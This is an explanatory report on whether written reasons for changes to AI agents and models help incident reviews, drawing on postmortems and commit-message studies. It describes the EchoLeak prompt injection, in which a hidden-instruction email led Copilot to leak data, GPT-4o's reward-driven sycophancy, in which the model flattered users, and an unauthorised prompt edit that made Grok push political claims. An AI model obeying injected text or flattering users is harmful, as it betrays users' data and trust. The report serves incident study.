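# Recording why AI systems were changed, and whether it helps reconstruct incidents

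## What is recorded when an AI system is changed, and what is left out?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to issue refunds or edit code. The people who run agents often replace the underlying model, rewrite its instructions or adjust a setting. A failure caused by one of these changes may appear only weeks later, after several more changes. Someone then has to hold an incident review (also called a postmortem), an organised study of what went wrong.

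Reviewers usually start with logs and version histories. A written reason for each change might help them reconstruct an incident, or it might add little to what they can already learn from logs, tests and colleagues. No known study compares AI incident investigations with and without such reasons, so the evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from published accounts of AI failures, research since the 1970s on recording design decisions, and the way other industries review accidents.

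### What an agent consists of, and how a change alters it

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Software around the model runs a loop: it sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the reply calls for, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) calls this loop the most basic infrastructure of an agent, and notes that people call the surrounding layer a "scaffold" or "harness" without agreeing on a definition. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) treats an agent as a model plus a harness. Its list of harness parts includes the system prompt (standing instructions the developer puts before every user's input), the tools and their descriptions, the control flow, and settings such as the choice of model and the randomness of its output. An agent's configuration is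 everything that shapes its behaviour at a given time: model version, prompts, thresholds, settings, tools and surrounding code.

Swapping the model can be as simple as changing one name in a file, but the effect is hard to predict, even when the new model is more capable in general. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured it in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* on the narrow task of grading from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage is to a search query. They changed only the model and counted how often its grade matched a human's exactly. Going from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact matches from 55.80% to 35.63% with a prompt that asks for a grade directly, but raised them from 38.95% to 45.06% with a prompt that first works through a list of questions. Averages can also hide losses. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite beat version 3.1 overall on the direct prompt, yet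 misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older version had got right. These models graded text and did not act through tools, so the figures apply to agents only by analogy.

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that kept a history of past sessions while working through series of linked tasks, such as purchases that depend on earlier purchases. When the researchers swapped the model partway through, the new model's behaviour shifted toward the old one's. A large model that inherited a small model's shopping history mentioned budgets and verification almost as rarely as the small model did. The small model scored about 35 percentage points higher at web shopping with the large model's history than with its own, though the researchers do not claim that inherited habits alone explain the scores. An investigator who reruns the new model without the old model's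 history could easily miss a failure that depends on it.

Sometimes an AI system's output changes even though nobody on the team has changed anything. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which reports a small manual trial, describes a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed its infrastructure without announcing it. Ordinary randomness in the model's output would explain the failure about as well, since the evidence is one function tested on two days.

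Prompts are written in prose, so people can edit them without programming. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes software that assembles the system prompt at start-up from separate parts, including a persona, behavioural rules, guidance on tools and memory from earlier sessions. People typically write these parts in configuration files. Prompts may also be stored separately from the code. OpenAI let customers keep prompts on its platform while their code held only an identifier and a version number, so a colleague comparing two versions of the code would see, at most, a changed version number. In its developer guide *Migrate from prompt objects*, OpenAI gave 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for this service and advised customers to move prompts into their code, where changes go through the same review as the product's logic. Mistral's *Create a reusable Prompt* describes a similar store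 of versioned prompts.

A threshold is a number at which the system acts differently. Suppose a refund agent attaches a confidence score to each decision and asks a human to approve anything below 0.90. If someone lowers the threshold to 0.80, the agent will issue a refund with a score of 0.85 without asking for approval, even though the model's output is the same as before.

Other thresholds are less visible. In the web search task that Choi and colleagues used, the software summarised earlier material once the input passed 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Lowering that limit would make an agent work from summaries sooner, and summaries leave out details. In a separate test, the researchers gave the small model summaries of the large model's history instead of the full text, and the share of remaining tasks it completed fell from 28.6% to 14.7%.

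### Activity log, change log and rationale

Three kinds of record are relevant to changes like these. The activity log records what the system received, produced and did. The change log records who changed the configuration, what they changed and when. The rationale gives the reasons for a decision: its aim, the alternatives, the evidence, the assumptions and the accepted risks. A change log entry and its rationale together form a change record.

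Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, tested how much an investigator can learn from the traces an agent leaves on disk. They installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions and compared the disk before and after each. The session transcripts, the most informative traces, contained the user's messages, every tool call with its arguments and result, and an entry for any change of model during a session. OpenClaw also keeps old copies of its settings file, so an investigator can compare consecutive copies and see what changed and roughly when.

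OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours and does not store the full text given to the model for each decision. If a user edits one of the agent's instruction files by hand, an investigator cannot recover the edit from the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert conclude that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation, because a model can respond differently to identical inputs.

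Activity logs often contain an agent's reasons for its actions, which are easy to mistake for the reasons people changed the system. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and OpenClaw saves whatever part of it the model's provider releases (for current Claude and Gemini models, summaries rather than the verbatim text). An investigator may learn from this why the agent picked a certain tool, but not why a person gave the agent that tool.

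One weakness of a rationale is that people write it before they know what will go wrong. For example, a note on the refund threshold might read "reviewers overloaded, tried 0.80 on 200 past refunds, no errors". An incident investigator can learn from it what the team believed and what it checked, but still has to find out by other means whether the belief was true and whether the threshold had anything to do with the failure.

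### Three questions for an incident review

A review of a failure in a changed agent has three questions to answer:

1. Which change mattered?
2. How did it produce the failure?
3. Why did people make the change, and why did they let it through?

A reviewer can often find which change mattered without knowing why anyone made it, either by comparing the change log with the activity log or by restoring old settings one at a time and rerunning the task. To work out how the change produced the failure, the reviewer needs the activity log and further tests such as ablation, which means removing one element (a line of a prompt, say) to measure its effect. Rerunning the agent can't show why people made the change, so the reviewer has to rely on their memories or on what they wrote down at the time. A recorded rationale might also help with the technical questions by giving the reviewer a specific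 assumption to test, but this has not yet been shown.

Recent proposals for investigating agents focus mostly on technical information. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, lists four questions that follow every incident: what exactly the agent did, whether the record is trustworthy, whether anyone can inspect or reproduce it later, and what changed and what that affected. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes that incident reports document the agent's context, actions, memory and degree of autonomy, and the origin of outside data. Neither list includes the developers' reasons for changing a system.

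*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collects agent incidents and assigns each a single root cause. When a report names several causes, the paper uses the one closest to the agent's decision. This suits the project's aim of reproducing incidents, but it obscures earlier human decisions. One example in the paper shows why this matters. A headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, while the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

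*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, calls aviation investigation the gold standard because investigators almost always study the organisational decisions behind the immediate technical failure, such as those about maintenance schedules and training. This evidence from another field supports asking why people made a change, but it doesn't show whether a written reason is the best way to find out.

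### A framework for finding causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on aviation and other safety-critical fields to sort the causes of AI agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from development and stay the same from one use to the next. The paper's examples include a changed prompt at xAI and a model update at OpenAI. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion. For instance, a support agent that usually looks up a customer's orders might give generic advice when the order system limits its requests. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent notices, understands, decides or acts, though Ezell and colleagues stress that the term does not imply a human-like mind. These errors arise from the other two kinds of factor and are the closest of the three to the harm.

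The main case is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | In the EchoLeak case | Information that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, surrounding code | The code around the model did not catch the malicious input | System prompts, logs of the surrounding code, system documentation, change logs |
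| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information available | An attacker's email sat in an inbox that Copilot could read | User prompts, outside text the agent read, details of its tools |
| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making, execution | Copilot may have failed to tell hidden commands from the user's request | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |

Reasoning traces and the record of responses and actions help test all three kinds of factor. In this scheme, change logs are relevant only to system factors.

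Ezell and colleagues ask developers and deployers to keep a change log for each new model version, to help investigators determine whether recent updates introduced problems. The log should cover the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update, and any changes to the surrounding code or other components. They do not explicitly ask for the reasons for a change. Some of the evidence behind a decision might be recorded elsewhere, since they also want developers to keep evaluation results and descriptions of risk mitigation, but none of the items they list covers the aim of a change, the alternatives or the accepted risks.

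Their catalogue of causes has the same gap. It includes a system prompt that inadvertently encourages undesirable behaviour, but has no heading for how the developers came to write or approve that prompt. Yet the aviation scheme they cite as a model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, devotes two of its four levels to organisational influences and unsafe supervision.

How long each record is kept also matters when a failure surfaces late. Activity logs contain users' data, and when Ezell and colleagues wrote, Claude's developer, Anthropic, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A reviewer who starts six weeks later may find no activity log. Change logs and rationales need not contain personal data, so a team has less reason to delete them as soon.

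### A line in Claude's prompt, September 2024

One example in the framework paper comes from a public change log. In August 2024 Anthropic promised to log changes to the default system prompts of its Claude apps, in a post that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* reproduces. Two weeks later it changed one of those prompts. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Sonnet 3.5*, the German edition of the log, gives the prompts of 12 July and 9 September 2024 and marks a new passage in the later one. The passage covers events after the model's cutoff date, the point at which its training knowledge ends. According to the passage, when asked about such events, "Claude never claims they are unverified or rumors" and only informs the user of the cutoff date.

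This is about as good as a change log entry could be, with the exact words, the date, and the text before and after, but it doesn't include the reason for the change. Ezell and colleagues had to guess. They suggested that Anthropic "may have" added the line because Claude gave confusing answers about recent news, which could mislead users who did not understand why it seemed not to know.

The guess is sensible, but different events could have led to the same wording. Users may have complained, an internal test may have found the problem, or someone may have anticipated a period of heavy news. An investigator would look for different evidence in each case. If the line had later caused trouble, for example by making Claude too ready to go along with invented stories, it would also matter whether anyone had considered that risk and accepted it.

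By 22 November 2024 Anthropic had reworded the instruction and added "since Claude can't know either way". This gives the model a reason to behave in a certain way, but it does not explain why the company added the instruction in September or what else it considered.

The example is limited evidence because it concerns a chat assistant, and Ezell and colleagues do not connect the line with any harm. Anthropic may well have an internal note on the change, or an employee who could quickly explain it. The case directly shows only the position of an outsider who has the complete text but no rationale.

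Outsiders were still guessing about the reasons for changes two years later. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a long new section on refusing to reproduce lyrics. News had broken within days that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. A connection is plausible, but he inferred it from the timing. The model and the prompt also changed together, so a user who noticed more refusals in Fable 5.1 would find it harder to tell which change was responsible.

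The published text is also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the pages for current models carry one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and the company does not publish the other versions. The page gives one reason for all the updates, which is to improve Claude's responses.

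## In known AI failures, what did knowing the reason for a change add?

After serious failures, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic publicly explained what they had changed and why. They published these accounts in 2025 or 2026, and two came from Anthropic. The accounts let us check in each case whether investigators learned anything from the reason for a change that they could not have learned from logs and tests. The 2018 case in which an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian is also useful because an independent agency investigated it.

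The cases involve different kinds of system. Claude Code is an AI agent, GPT-4o and Grok failed as chatbots, and the Uber car did not use a language model. These cases are a handful of well-publicised failures, so they can show how knowing the reason for a change might help, but not how often it does.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In March 2026 some users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes. Each affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a widespread but uneven decline. Staff began investigating in early March. At first they could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither their own use of the product nor their evaluations (standard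 sets of test tasks) reproduced the problem.

On 4 March Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default effort level, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At the high level the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests the medium level was much quicker on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic explained this to users in a message inside the product when it made the change.

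Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic tried making the setting easier to notice, but most people stayed on the default, and the company reversed its decision on 7 April.

A change log entry reading "default effort: high to medium", with no reason given, would have been enough to find this change and see how it did harm, since less reasoning generally means worse output. But the reason shows that nothing had malfunctioned. Anthropic had expected some loss of quality and accepted it in return for speed. A reviewer who knows this can stop looking for a bug and ask whether the tradeoff was a good one. Anthropic decided that it was "the wrong tradeoff", but does not say whether the loss was larger than its tests had indicated or users minded it more than expected.

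The change of 26 March was harder to trace. A language model must process the whole conversation at each step, so Anthropic stores its earlier processing in a cache to make the next request cheaper and faster. The cache discards the saved copy after a period of inactivity, and a returning user then has to pay to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that cost, Anthropic planned for the software to delete Claude's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, and then go back to keeping the full history.

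The code instead deleted it on every turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had done things, and users noticed it forgetting things, repeating itself and choosing odd tools.

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the product displayed Claude's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The code had passed human review, automated review and several layers of tests. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds, which fits the company's promise to have more of them use the public version.

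Knowing the purpose of this change helps explain how it caused the failure. An investigator who found code that deletes old reasoning on every turn, without knowing its purpose, might think it was working as intended, since developers may delete text deliberately to save money. Learning that the developers wanted only one deletion after each idle period would show the investigator that the code was a mistake.

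Knowing the purpose also exposes a second oddity, which is that a change Anthropic made to save users money seems to have raised their costs. The repeated deletions meant that later requests no longer matched the cached copy, and the company believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. That contradiction is a reason to examine the change more closely, but only someone who knows the aim can see it.

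Anthropic does not say that anyone found the bug this way. Nor does it say whether somebody had written the purpose down beforehand or the engineers simply remembered it. The reviewers who approved the code presumably knew what it was for and missed the bug anyway. (In a later test, Anthropic's automated review tool caught it when running on Opus 4.7 with the relevant code repositories, but not when running on Opus 4.6.)

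The last of the three changes was an addition to the system prompt, released on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7. The model was wordy, so the addition limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed a longer answer. Anthropic had tested the addition for several weeks and seen no loss in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure their effect, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the addition on 20 April.

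The ablation would have worked just as well if nobody had known why the line was there. Among these cases, this is the clearest example of a test finding a harmful change without help from a rationale. The ablation did depend on the right evaluation, since weeks of testing with a narrower set of evaluations had found nothing.

Knowing the reason helps more with deciding what to do next. Anthropic wrote the prompt line to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but it also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Someone who sees only the prompt can't tell that the line was meant for Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since added guidance that a change made for one model should apply only to that model.

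The reason also suggests how the line did harm, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic had already noticed that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so forcing it to be brief carried a foreseeable risk. This explanation doesn't fit the ablation perfectly, because the score also fell for Opus 4.6, which was less wordy. Anthropic says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the wording of the limit may be only part of the cause.

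Most of the remedies Anthropic announced concern testing, such as running a broad set of evaluations for every prompt change and releasing risky changes gradually. It also promised tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. It did not list missing reasons for changes among the causes of the delay. Perhaps its engineers knew all the reasons they needed, or perhaps knowing them would not have helped much with faults they could not reproduce.

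### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains the update and the decision to release it.

The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI hoped they would make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's reason for using it was that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

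OpenAI recognised the problem within two days by watching early use and reading feedback. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to soften the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. Restoring the old version reversed all the update's changes at once, so it could not show which of them caused the problem. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI reports no test of the changes separately, so its account of how the update caused the failure is an informed guess.

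OpenAI is much more specific about why people approved the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their comments were about tone and style more than sycophancy, and OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed or dismissed their doubts. The company released the update because it gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague concerns.

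An activity log or version history would not normally record that choice, and knowing about it affected the remedy. OpenAI committed to blocking launches because of qualitative concerns, even when the measurements look good. A reviewer who knew only about the reward signals might have corrected those and left the approval process unchanged.

Comparing the reasons for different decisions can also reveal a shared assumption. OpenAI added the thumbs signal because it treated users' approval as a sign of quality, and then it launched the model because users in the trial approved of it. If people like being flattered, the training and the check on it both favor flattery. OpenAI comes close to saying this when it admits that its user trials lacked the right signals. A reviewer could have spotted the assumption by comparing written reasons for the two decisions.

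The testers' doubts are harder to interpret. OpenAI writes that they "were hinting at something important", but hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened, can make a vague remark look like a warning. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine.

### Grok, May 2025

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes the replies and xAI's explanation. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process for prompts. The new text directed Grok to give a specific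 response on a political topic.

xAI said that it had investigated thoroughly, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that it reversed the edit. It did not describe how it found the edit, but the precise time suggests that some record of the change survived. It gave no reason for the edit. Engadget notes that the company also did not say what had happened to the people involved.

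The missing reason didn't stop xAI from identifying the change, and it is fairly clear how the change caused the failure, since someone told the model what to say and it complied. The public still doesn't know why that person made the change. They may have wanted to spread a political message, or they may have been trying clumsily to correct Grok's earlier answers on the subject. The reason affects which remedy is appropriate, because tighter access helps against sabotage, while preventing well-meant edits from going wrong depends more on testing and supervision.

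Requiring a written reason for every change would probably not have produced one here, because a team would normally enforce that rule during review, and this edit skipped review. Someone with a purpose to hide could also have written a false reason. The rule might still have helped xAI notice the edit sooner. If every legitimate change had a recorded reason, an edit without one would stand out when someone compared the changes with the records.

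Outsiders had good reason to want more detail. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and xAI had not clarified whether the edit of 14 May was responsible. xAI's main concession was to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing and tracking code, where the public can review every change, though not necessarily the reason for it.

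### A workaround in Claude's software, August 2025

Seven months before the Claude Code postmortem, Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), about the systems that run its models. It describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and another made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected how Claude chose its next word, and it had a longer history.

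A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one of the most probable. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a bug that occasionally lost a token when the model ran at a temperature of zero, a setting at which the most probable token is always chosen. The bug arose partly because the calculation mixed two levels of numerical precision, so different steps could produce different results for which token was most probable.

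On 26 August 2025 the engineers released a rewrite of the sampling code and removed the workaround, because they mistakenly believed they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault that nobody had noticed. To save time, the sampler used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Its designers had accepted small errors among the least likely ones, but with certain batch sizes and model configurations the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token altogether.

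The fault was very hard to diagnose. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, sometimes depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which Claude had gone wrong. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status page for the incident, shows that the company added Opus 3 as another affected model on 12 September, more than two weeks after the rewrite.

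Anthropic also lacked a good way of connecting complaints with recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to a routine change made that day to how the company distributed requests across its servers. The change raised the share of requests to the Sonnet 4 model that went to the wrong servers from 0.8% at first to 16% at the peak. To make the link, the engineers needed a change log they could compare with the complaints, which is a more basic tool than a record of the reasons for changes.

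Still, the reason for removing the workaround rests on a belief that a reviewer can test. If the root cause is gone, the sampler should not lose tokens without the workaround. A note recording this belief would have been a good lead for an investigator who had not been involved in December. McAllister does not say whether such a note existed, or whether the belief played any part in the search.

The same case shows how an accurate reason can mislead. A careful engineer in December would have written that the workaround was added because the sampler lost tokens at temperature zero. In August, that note would have supported removing the workaround, since the new code seemed to solve that problem. Nobody knew in December that the workaround also served another function.

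Another old reason was out of date. Anthropic had used the approximate method because the exact one was too slow. While working on the fault, the engineers found that the exact method was no longer too slow and switched to it, with a small loss of efficiency. If someone had rechecked the assumption earlier, Anthropic might have dropped the approximate method before it did any harm.

### An Uber test car, March 2018

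On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

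Uber's developers had programmed the software to wait one second if avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 0.71 g (seven metres per second squared) or a very abrupt change in braking. This gave the software time to check whether the danger was real and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked only if braking at the permitted level could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, although the police calculated that it could have braked at an average of 0.92 g on that road.

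The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The one-second delay used up most of that time, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently when there was no danger. Uber's setup also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars worked on the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them.

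The investigators worked out the sequence of events from data. Uber gave them recordings of the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of the sensor readings before the crash. They also checked the car's movements against the Volvo's own recorders. They relied on the companies' accounts for the reasons. The NTSB attributes the explanation for the delay to a statement by Uber's self-driving division rather than to anything the developers wrote when they chose the limits.

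The data mattered because Uber's earlier explanation gave roughly the right reason for restricting the car's braking but was wrong about what the car could do. In 2018, Just Auto reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that, according to Uber, emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. The final report gives much the same motive but describes a system that could brake up to a limit, after a delay, and only when braking could prevent the crash.

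Knowing the motive made the NTSB's criticism more precise. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable in a system under development, where developers expect false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, and to the lack of other safeguards. Uber's main safeguard was the operator, but in the autumn of 2017 the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, because it could then run more test cars and a new tablet had simplified the second operator's work. Each decision had an understandable reason, but the braking design depended on human attention while Uber was reducing the number of operators. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

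The reasons for switching off the Volvo system also helped with the repair, because each was a problem engineers could solve. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority. The factory braking then stayed on during tests. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfectly working sensors, that system would have avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

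Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash, so the result doesn't show whether its original worry was justified.

### Comparing the cases

| Change | How investigators identified it | When the company gave a reason | What the reason added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower default effort | User complaints | In the product, at the time | The loss of quality was an accepted cost |
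| Claude Code: clearing old reasoning | More than a week of investigation | After the failure | The code did not do what its developers intended |
| Claude Code: length limit | Ablation | After the failure | Its developers were responding to one model's wordiness |
| GPT-4o: combined update | Early use and user feedback | After the failure | Good numbers had outweighed testers' doubts |
| Grok: prompt edit | Internal investigation, method unpublished | Never | Nothing, as xAI gave none |
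| Claude: workaround removed | Investigation of intermittent errors | After the failure | The engineers believed they had fixed the cause |
| Uber: braking delay | Vehicle data | After the crash | Uber had been guarding against false alarms |

In these accounts, people found the change that mattered through complaints, tests and recorded data, sometimes slowly. None of the accounts credits a stated reason with finding it. The reasons helped most in explaining why people had made a change and let it through, and in the GPT-4o and Uber cases that explanation clearly influenced the remedy.

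The caching bug is the only case where the purpose of a change is strong evidence about how it caused the failure, and even there a vague reason would not have been enough. A note such as "reduce delays when users resume old sessions" is consistent with deleting the reasoning once or every time. Either a design document or a test that checks for a single deletion could specify that the reasoning should be deleted only once, so the benefit comes from stating the intended behaviour exactly, whatever the kind of record.

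All of this evidence has serious weaknesses. The four recent accounts come from the companies responsible, which wrote them after the failure and had customers to reassure. When critics questioned Anthropic's openness about Claude Code, it replied that it had documented the technical causes "in full" (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders cannot check this because they see the postmortem but not the records behind it. The Uber investigation was far more open, with the NTSB releasing more than 400 pages of reports and supporting documents (Fortune, 2019), but there too the reasons came from the company after the crash. Anthropic explained the effort setting to users at the time, but it is unclear whether any of the other reasons were written down before something went wrong.

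Companies are also selective about what they explain. In its September postmortem, Anthropic wrote, "We don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies are unlikely to publish postmortems of failures that a team traced quickly, perhaps because someone had left a helpful note, or of failures that nobody ever explained.

Finally, no account shows how the investigation would have gone without the reasons. Grok is the closest comparison, since xAI identified the edit but published no reason for it. But an instruction to talk about a particular subject is much easier to recognise as the cause than a caching bug that appears only after an hour's pause, so we can learn little about the value of knowing the reason by comparing the cases.

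## How often do teams write down why they changed a prompt or model?

Public code repositories show everyday practice better than company postmortems, which reveal little about what teams write down when they make a change, because anyone can read what developers wrote in them at the time. Most of these projects use Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files. Developers save their changes in batches called commits and attach a short note, the commit message, to each one.

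### Prompt changes up to August 2024

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) found 1,262 prompt changes in 243 Python projects on GitHub. The study started from an existing collection of prompts and kept those with at least 15 words, from fairly popular projects with at least ten contributors and six months of active development. It then traced the files containing prompts through their history up to 1 August 2024.

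These changes came with 931 commit messages. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3, to pick out the messages that referred to a prompt change, and it found 204 (21.9%). They sorted those by hand and found that 142 were general, such as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts", and only 62 were specific.

A message could count as specific without giving a reason. "Fix context position in Llama2 QA prompt" counted as specific, though it describes little more than the edit. Another message gave an aim, saying that the developer had modified a prompt so that GPT-3.5 would produce questions in the correct format more reliably. The researchers did not count these two kinds separately, so at most 62 of the 931 messages (6.7%) gave a reason for the prompt change, and the true figure is probably lower. None of the paper's examples mention alternatives or accepted risks, which a full rationale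 would cover.

One likely explanation is that developers were often adding a feature, so they wrote about the feature and may have treated the prompt as a detail. About 60% of the commits that changed a prompt were adding a feature, according to an automatic classification, but this figure is rough because the method has a reported accuracy of only 51%.

The 6.7% ceiling holds only if Llama 3 found nearly every relevant message, and the paper does not report how many it missed. The researchers also did not search review discussions, tickets or separate decision records, where developers may have explained changes at length. Many of the prompts were for one narrow task, such as writing a database query, so they were simpler than an agent's system prompt. Private companies may also record changes differently from public Python projects.

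Tafreshipour and colleagues also tried to test whether documented prompt changes had worked as intended, but only 7 of 101 projects had test cases or sample inputs that the researchers could run. The output changed as intended in four projects, stayed the same in two, and changed in a way the developers had not asked for in one. Seven projects are too few to give a reliable rate, but the results suggest that a developer's stated aim is poor evidence of what a change did.

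### Ordinary commit messages

Developers seem to explain ordinary code changes much more often than prompt changes. In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) read 1,597 messages from five popular Java projects and checked whether each said what had changed and why. On average, about 56% gave both, 28% described the change without a reason, 12% gave a reason without describing the change, and the rest gave neither. About 68% therefore included a reason, roughly ten times the upper bound for prompt changes.

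Much of that gap comes from how the researchers counted. Tian and colleagues counted a commit as explained if it linked to an issue report or a review discussion, or if the reason was obvious, as with a typo fix. They left out commits that mixed several changes, and they picked projects they expected to have some good messages. Prompt changes may well get less explanation than ordinary code changes, but these two studies can't show how much less.

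The share of messages explaining both what changed and why also varied widely among the five projects, from about 42% to 82%.

Commit messages seem to help with finding and fixing faults. Islam and Zacchiroli (2026), in *On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance*, reviewed 97 papers on this, published between 2004 and May 2025. Some of the papers report that software predicts bugs more accurately from messages and code changes together than from either alone, which suggests that the messages contain information the code lacks. But researchers rarely relied on messages alone, and in 78 of the papers they also used the code changes. Islam and Zacchiroli conclude that messages often don't make clear what a change was for.

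Most of this research is about automated tools. Machine learning or other AI methods appear in 72 of the 97 papers, and controlled experiments are uncommon. The papers therefore offer little evidence on whether better messages would help a person reviewing an incident reach the right answer sooner.

### What researchers have measured since 2024

The most thorough recent study is *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), in which Paixão, Tavares and colleagues examined the instructions built into coding agents. They ran nearly every release published before 25 August 2026 and intercepted each one's first request to its model to see the instructions and tool descriptions the model received. They then compared each release with the next.

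Four of the agents have public code: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code and OpenCode. For these, the researchers used a language model to trace each difference back to the commits that caused it. Human reviewers checked a sample of 798 links and found 795 correct. The researchers then looked for reasons for the changes in commit messages, pull requests (proposals to merge a change, which colleagues can review), review comments and linked issues.

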